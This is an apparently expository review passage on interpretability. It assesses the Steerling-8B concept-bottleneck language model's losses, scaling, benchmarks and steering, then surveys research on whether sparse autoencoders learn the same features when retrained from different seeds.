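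The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown head. They can discourage that head from repeating labelled concepts, but they can't remove leakage from the known head's activations. Guide Labs tries to prevent leakage by randomly replacing $\hat k$ with $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ during training, which removes any extra information hidden in an activation from the known part. The replacement rate fell from 100% to 50% during the main run and to zero in mid-training. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures leakage, so it is unclear how well this worked.

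### Dependence without covariance

Like DIP-VAE's covariance penalty, the independence loss removes only linear dependence. Suppose the known part takes three values equally often, and the unknown part is always its square:

| Known part | Unknown part | Product |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, which here is $0 - 0\times\tfrac23 = 0$. The independence loss is therefore zero even though the known part completely determines the unknown part. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the information the unknown part contains.

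Madsen and colleagues argue that removing linear dependence is exactly what attribution requires, because the scores are linear in the two parts. With zero covariance, the variances of the two parts' contributions to a score do add up, but an "unknown" concept may still not represent anything new. In the example, the unknown part only indicates whether the known part is at one of its extremes.

Although the loss adjusts for the number of dimensions and tokens, it also depends on the size of the vectors. Halving $\hat u$ reduces the loss to a quarter without changing any correlation, so a lower value in a larger model could reflect smaller vectors rather than better separation.

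Madsen and colleagues report no ablation of the independence loss, so we don't know how the parts would have separated without it. Their ablations cover the block size, the masking schedule, the number and construction of the unknown concepts, the residual and the replacement schedules. During the main run, the independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of training and then rose sharply, which they attribute to heavier masking and less frequent replacement with labels. In mid-training they added a second penalty, on covariance between the known part and the residual. The original loss then fell by 19%, but the masking and several other settings changed at the same time.

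### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes with and without the concept module to measure how it affects loss. One family of models was autoregressive (trained to predict the next token), and the other used Steerling-8B's masked training. For each version, they fitted a power law relating the best loss to training compute, and separately estimated the loss a model would reach with unlimited parameters and data.

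| | Autoregressive | Autoregressive, with concepts | Masked | Masked, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of compute | −0.060 | −0.070 | −0.053 | −0.072 |
| Estimated limit of the loss | 1.86 | 1.19 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

A more negative exponent means faster improvement. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. Extrapolating the fits implies that models with concepts would eventually overtake those without, which seems unlikely. The paper's explanation is that the module handicaps small models. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B.

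The range of compute is too narrow to establish how the concept module's effect on loss changes with scale. Madsen and colleagues describe their study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the compute used for models without concepts varies only by a factor of 17 (from $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations), and for models with concepts by a factor of 31. The 90% confidence interval for the limit of the masked models with concepts runs from about 0.1 to 2.5. Steerling-8B used far more compute, $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations, but Guide Labs did not train a version without the module, so the module's effect on loss at that scale was not measured. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

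The module's share of parameters should fall below 1% in the largest models if the list of concepts stays the same, but Guide Labs hopes to expand the list to millions. The known head needs about 8,200 parameters per concept at Steerling-8B's width, so a million labelled concepts would add about eight billion parameters and double the size of the model.

A small drop in performance is also less surprising when the hidden state passes through unchanged. Removing the residual, which creates a genuine bottleneck, clearly raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss and lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, from about 36% to 31%.

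The next table compares the average benchmark scores of Steerling-8B and other open models of similar size, before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
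| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before tuning, Steerling-8B scores about 10% below the average of the other models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It scores about 16% below LLaDA, which also learns by filling in masked tokens, and 23% below OLMo 2. After tuning, it scores 26% below the others' average. The concept module may not be the cause, since Steerling-8B also had less compute and little training on mathematics and code, and Madsen and colleagues believe that too much masking damaged its knowledge.

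### Do the concepts improve with scale?

Four metrics track the concept module. *Concept contribution* is the share of a token's score that comes from known and unknown concepts, calculated from absolute values. For *known concept alignment*, Mistral rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matches the tokens whose scores its direction raises most. The other two metrics are the concept and independence losses on new text.

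| Metric | After the main run | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four metrics improved with compute in the smaller models, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that models built this way become easier to understand as they grow. The trends are encouraging, but the metrics are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear.

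The reported concept loss of 0.002 is very weak evidence that the known head can detect concepts, because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In the tests of Atlas, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. If that is typical, a known head that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022.

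Concept contribution counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so most of the 88% measured after mid-training could come from concepts without a fixed meaning. Contributions that cancel can also inflate the metric. Suppose the labelled concepts add 10 to a score, the unlabelled concepts subtract 9 and the residual adds 2. The metric is then (10 + 9)/(10 + 9 + 2), or 90%, although the residual supplies two thirds of the final score of 3.

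Alignment is the more relevant measure, and no loss in the main run trained it directly. But Mistral also created the tags and named the concepts, so its ratings are not an independent check.

The paper reports that Steerling-8B separated the known and unknown parts better than expected from the small models, with an independence loss of 1.55 instead of the predicted 2.16. That prediction used only total compute. A second fit, which treats model size and training data separately and explains the small models' results better, predicted a loss of 0.62, so the separation was worse than this fit predicted.

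### Tests with people and steering

To test the names in the Atlas library, Madsen and colleagues took 100 concepts and listed words that are unusually common in chunks labelled with each one. Nine people saw only these words, suggested names, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of their 303 responses and the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated competing names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the names people suggested averaged 3.50, while names taken from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less.

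This is good evidence that the names make sense to people, although the sample is small. It does not test Steerling-8B, because the words came from labelled text rather than from the model's activations.

The steering experiments do test the model. Guide Labs steers it towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the hidden states in the later layers. For 72 random concepts, Mistral gave the output two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

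| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly works, but it lowers output quality. Even after mid-training, its combined score is no better than that of describing the concept. After the main run, roughly a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Mid-training therefore included short phases that rewarded the model for activating an added concept and for producing words typical of it. In a separate ablation, these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark results almost unchanged.

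The experiments show that the learned directions can influence the text, but not that the activations correctly explain predictions made without steering. Steering may also affect concepts other than the intended one, because 33,732 directions in 4,096 dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. Moving the hidden state along one direction must also move it along some of the others. Madsen and colleagues write that giving each concept its own direction avoids superposition, but superposition means packing more directions than dimensions into one space, as this model does.

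### Would another training run find the same concepts?

The labels specify the intended meaning of each known concept, so two training runs should at least roughly agree on which texts contain it, but the labels do not determine the concept's direction or its contribution to a particular token's score. Two runs could therefore explain the same prediction differently, even though they use the same list of concepts and the same method of attribution. Madsen and colleagues argue that the "interface" stays the same across runs because this list and method do not change.

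Nothing comparable anchors the unknown concepts. The losses depend on them only through their sum $\hat u$, so any other set of directions and activations that gives the same sums fits equally well. Activations can't be negative, and after the main run only the 128 strongest unknown concepts count for each token. These limits rule out some alternatives, but the paper does not prove that only one remains.

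Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the model was never explicitly trained to learn, including British spelling, typographical errors and the word "you" in six languages. These examples suggest that some unknown concepts have clear meanings, but people identified those meanings after training, and a second training run might divide the same information differently.

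Madsen and colleagues criticise sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in trained models, because different seeds produce different features. They report no test of whether their own model also varies with the seed. Repeating the main run would take about 161,000 GPU-hours, but they could have retrained one of the small models with another seed and compared its concepts and attributions.

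All the measurements in the paper come from Guide Labs, and a general web search found no independent evaluation of them. Outsiders can run the model, though, as a developer did on a desktop computer for Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*.

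## Sparse autoencoders retrained from different seeds

Steerling-8B learns its known concepts from labels while it trains. A sparse autoencoder is instead trained without labels to find concepts in a language model that is already trained. It rewrites one layer's activations, the numbers that layer computes for each token, as a combination of a few latents chosen from thousands. The language model stays fixed, so retraining here means retraining only the autoencoder.

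For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes latents $z_j$, most of them zero, and the decoder returns

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant and each latent has its own direction $d_j$ of length one. Researchers in this field call a latent together with its direction a *feature*, and the full set of directions a *dictionary*. There are two common ways to keep most latents at zero. L1 training minimises

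$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|,$$

so every active latent adds to the loss. TopK training has no such penalty, but keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. A typical autoencoder might have 4,096 latents for activations with 768 entries, with $k = 40$.

### What sparsity limits

Sparsity limits how many latents are active at once, but it does not limit total information as a KL term does, because active latents have no added noise and their values can be as precise as the computer allows. With 40 active latents out of 4,096, the choice of which ones are active can by itself convey about 320 bits. Sparsity also does not require latents to be independent, so those for "London" and "England" may often be active together.

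A sparsity penalty can distinguish a set of axes from its rotation, unlike a penalty on total information or dependence. Suppose every activation is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Latents along these axes have an L1 penalty of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both latents are active with magnitude 0.71, and the penalty is 1.41. The penalty is lower on the original axes because the two factors never occur together. If the factors were independent Gaussians with equal variance, the average penalty would be the same at every angle.

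A unique answer is harder to obtain when there are more latents than dimensions. For example, given the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) in a plane, the activation (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two and about 1.41 times the third. With $k=1$, only the third direction can represent this activation, but $k=2$ allows either description.

The general rule depends on the *spark* of the dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If two different codes, each with at most $k$ active latents, gave the same output, then some set of at most $2k$ directions would be linearly dependent. A spark above $2k$ makes this impossible, so each output has at most one such code. The spark in the example is 3, which is enough for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$. However, this rule assumes the dictionary is known, and training has to find the dictionary too.

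### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. The order of latents is arbitrary, so they matched latents between the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

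By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their features. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the overlap was only 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in only one run. The overlap fell with more latents or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 training gave more overlap than TopK training. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the reverse, and TopK was among their most consistent methods on Pythia-160M. They measured the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions, which was about 0.80 for TopK. This measure may explain part of the disagreement, because their L1 autoencoder had more features that were rarely active, and such features lower the average. They also tuned each method for the highest agreement between seeds, so 0.80 is close to a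 best case.

A larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on a layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity with that feature was at least 0.7. They call a feature *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%. The table includes their comparison with other training methods. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold.

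| Training | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

With about 60 active latents, L1 training is more stable than TopK but reconstructs less accurately, leaving 16.7% of the variance unexplained compared with 10.8%. Poorer reconstruction cannot fully explain L1's greater stability, because L1 is still more stable when the two methods explain almost the same variance (second and third rows). However, L1 uses nearly three times as many active latents to reach that level.

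### Unstable features in a shared subspace

Longer training reduces instability but doesn't remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. To test whether these features are just noise, they compared the subspaces that the features' directions span in different runs. The main directions of variation in one run's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation in another's. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked almost as well in another.

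Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often recover the same region of activation space but with different axes. This is the rotation problem confined to part of the space. However, the region's effective dimension is about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable features, so two such regions would overlap considerably by chance. The classifier is better evidence, because it shows that unstable features lie in recognisably different directions from the rest.

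They also tested the explanation on synthetic data with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Different choices of axes within the plane can't fully explain the low rate. The matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, allows angles of up to about 46 degrees, so four evenly spaced directions in the plane would match every direction in it. The autoencoders must have learned very few directions there, or directions that point partly out of the plane.

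Recurring features can still help build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new autoencoder with those that recurred most often. After brief tuning, the new autoencoder was more stable than an ordinary TopK autoencoder and explained nearly as much variance. However, the method requires several full training runs, and the tuning made some features less reproducible again.

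### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to avoid those extra runs. They trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M from three seeds at each of three values of $k$. Each autoencoder had 8,192 latents for 512 dimensions and was trained on a billion tokens. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs, and a latent as live if it fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens. The last two columns give the AUC for telling stable features from unstable ones, where 0.5 is chance.

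| $k$ | Stable | Live | Prediction, six statistics | Prediction, firing frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 97.3% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
| 128 | 55.7% | 89.4% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21.4% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

"Stable" is a weaker label here than in the GPT-2 experiment, because a feature that reappears in only 80% of runs still has a 64% chance of matching in two other runs.

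At $k=256$, 69% of latents never fired, and only 16% of the live ones were stable. Dead latents therefore explain only part of the instability, and adjusting the cosine threshold for chance matches did not fully account for the rest. Another possible reason is that the codes are not unique. The spark cannot exceed 513 in 512 dimensions, so under the uniqueness rule 256 is the largest $k$ for which codes could be unique even without reconstruction error. With the error that occurs in practice, many different codes would probably fit almost equally well. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

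The six statistics are how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires, how much removing it raises the reconstruction error, the size of its encoder weights, its encoder bias, and *neighbour crowding*. Crowding is the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It was the best single predictor, at 0.816 for $k = 64$. More crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions.

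Two checks count against the possibility that crowding predicts matches only because a crowded feature is more likely to lie near some direction in another run. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary, crowding no longer predicted matches. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03.

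The predictor also worked well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, which rose to 0.772 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the test left out features that matched in only one of the other two runs, which should be the hardest to classify. Every run also used the same data order, so we don't know whether stable features would still appear if the order changed.

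### A penalty on the weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, the share of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict standard rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Much of this increase came from removing other features. At $k=40$, the penalty reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features may therefore have grown only from about 328 (2% of 16,384) to about 595 (35% of 1,699), far less than their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare the penalised dictionary with an unpenalised one of the same size.

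Their baseline is also unusually unstable. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of decoder directions had a match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable at $k=64$ on the same layer of the same model. Differences in the training set-up could explain much of the gap, since Lim and colleagues used a dictionary half as large and stability in their runs rose steeply with training length. The penalty might therefore help less with a better-trained baseline.

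### When are sparse codes unique?

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect agreement between seeds. They adapt a theorem for dictionaries in which different codes with $k$ active latents always give different outputs. For such a dictionary with $K$ latents, there is a set of $k\binom{K}{k}^2$ codes whose outputs determine the dictionary and the codes up to order and scale. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training encourages the required conditions, including zero reconstruction error.

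Language-model activations do not come close to meeting these conditions. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, the theorem requires more than $10^{194}$ examples. Even with two active latents, it would require $1.4\times10^{14}$, far more than the 500 million tokens in Song and colleagues' experiment. The reconstruction error isn't zero either. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the autoencoders could still agree, but the theorem cannot explain why.

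Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, so researchers often check the cosines between directions instead. If the largest cosine is $\mu$, then $(2k-1)\mu < 1$ guarantees unique codes that a simple greedy search can find. With $k=40$, $\mu$ would have to be below 0.013. By the Welch bound, any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with a cosine of 0.033 or more, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition.

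The spark condition is much easier to satisfy, since the spark need only exceed 80 and randomly chosen directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a structured decoder and derives a spark above $2k$ for it, which makes the code unique for a given dictionary when reconstruction is exact. It is harder to keep codes similar when reconstruction is imperfect and each run learns its own dictionary.

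Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a result for that case. Two autoencoders have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to a signed permutation, if four conditions hold:

- Both have a low reconstruction error on essentially every input.
- The latents active for any two inputs, taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions. More exactly, $\|Dz\|^2$ stays within a factor of $1\pm\delta$ of $\|z\|^2$ for every code that uses only those latents.
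- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The strengths of the active latents vary enough within each combination.

The difference between the two autoencoders shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. To approach these conditions, Nelson and colleagues allowed negative latents, added a penalty that encourages perpendicular directions, and finally replaced the encoder with a more flexible five-step one. The table shows the reconstruction error and the overlap between the active latents of two runs, where 1 means full overlap. DINOv2 is a vision model, and the synthetic data come from a known random dictionary.

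| Autoencoder | Synthetic, error | Synthetic, overlap | Pythia-160M, error | Pythia-160M, overlap | DINOv2, error | DINOv2, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| With negative latents | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

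On synthetic data, the error almost disappears and the codes agree almost perfectly, as the theorem predicts. On real activations, the autoencoder with the lowest error has the lowest overlap. Every input vector has length one, so an error of 0.148 is about 15% of its squared length, which is far from the limit in which the theorem guarantees agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to optimisation, but their results do not rule out the possibility that the theorem's assumptions fail.

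The evidence for nearly perpendicular directions is also indirect. The measure averages squared deviations over about 80 latents at a time, while the theorem depends on the largest deviation. A pair of identical latents would violate the condition completely but add only 0.025 to the measure. Four such pairs could therefore be present at the value reported for Pythia-160M with the penalty, 0.114. Latents that never fire also violate the third condition.

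The results also show that autoencoders with similar dictionaries can produce different codes. For the ordinary TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M, paired directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same (an overlap of 0.398). A direction's label may therefore carry over to a new run even though the matching latent fires on different tokens.

### Recurrence, meaning and use

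It is easy to confuse the claims that a feature recurs across seeds, that people can understand it, and that the language model uses it.

A feature can be easy to interpret and still not recur when the autoencoder is retrained from a different seed. In one of Paulo and Belrose's runs, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this description, another language model predicted with an accuracy of 0.865 where the feature fired, yet the feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with its match in the second run. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many features still received high scores for their descriptions, but hardly any recurred.

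Not every recurring feature is readable, either. Stable features in the trained GPT-2 had better descriptions on average, and Song and colleagues found that closely matched features usually receive similar descriptions. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, only about 6,500 of the roughly 8,500 stable features had a description that scored above 0.7. About 1,000 of the roughly 1,600 unstable features did too.

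Testing what the model uses requires changing its activations and observing the effect on its output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. Removing unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features. This is good evidence that stable features matter more on average, but it does not establish that GPT-2 uses any particular stable feature. If a direction in the activations had no effect on later layers, every autoencoder could still learn it, because doing so would reduce the reconstruction error.

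A readable description is also weak evidence that the model uses a feature. Jedryszek and Crook added features' directions to the activations and had another model judge whether the text moved towards the described concept. This worked in 6.3% of attempts without the weight penalty and 13.0% with it. The correlation between a feature's description score and its success was only 0.06 without the penalty and 0.14 with it. The improvement is uncertain because the test excluded 115 of the penalised autoencoder's 300 sampled features, which had no valid description. Counting them as failures would reduce 13.0% to 8.0%. The tests also used one fixed steering strength, so some features may have failed only because it was too low or too high for them.

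Conversely, a model may use information that no single recurring feature represents. If it uses a two-dimensional quantity with no natural axes, each autoencoder can divide the plane differently. The shared subspaces in GPT-2 are consistent with this, although Gerasimov and colleagues did not show that the model uses them as units.

Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied small networks trained to solve physical equations. Some latents closely followed known quantities, such as the gradient of a temperature field, with correlations of up to 0.95, but only 1–2% of the latents matched across seeds with a cosine above 0.7, even with L1 training. On average, 77 to 141 latents were active in a space of 128 dimensions, where the spark rule cannot guarantee unique codes when more than 64 are active.

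Patil and colleagues also claim that these latents have localised causal effects. They removed a latent's contribution from the network's last hidden layer and found that the output changed mainly where the latent was active. But the output is a linear function of that layer, so the change is always the latent's activation multiplied by a constant. Any direction from any seed would pass this test if its latent were active only in a small region, whether or not that direction functions as a unit in the network.
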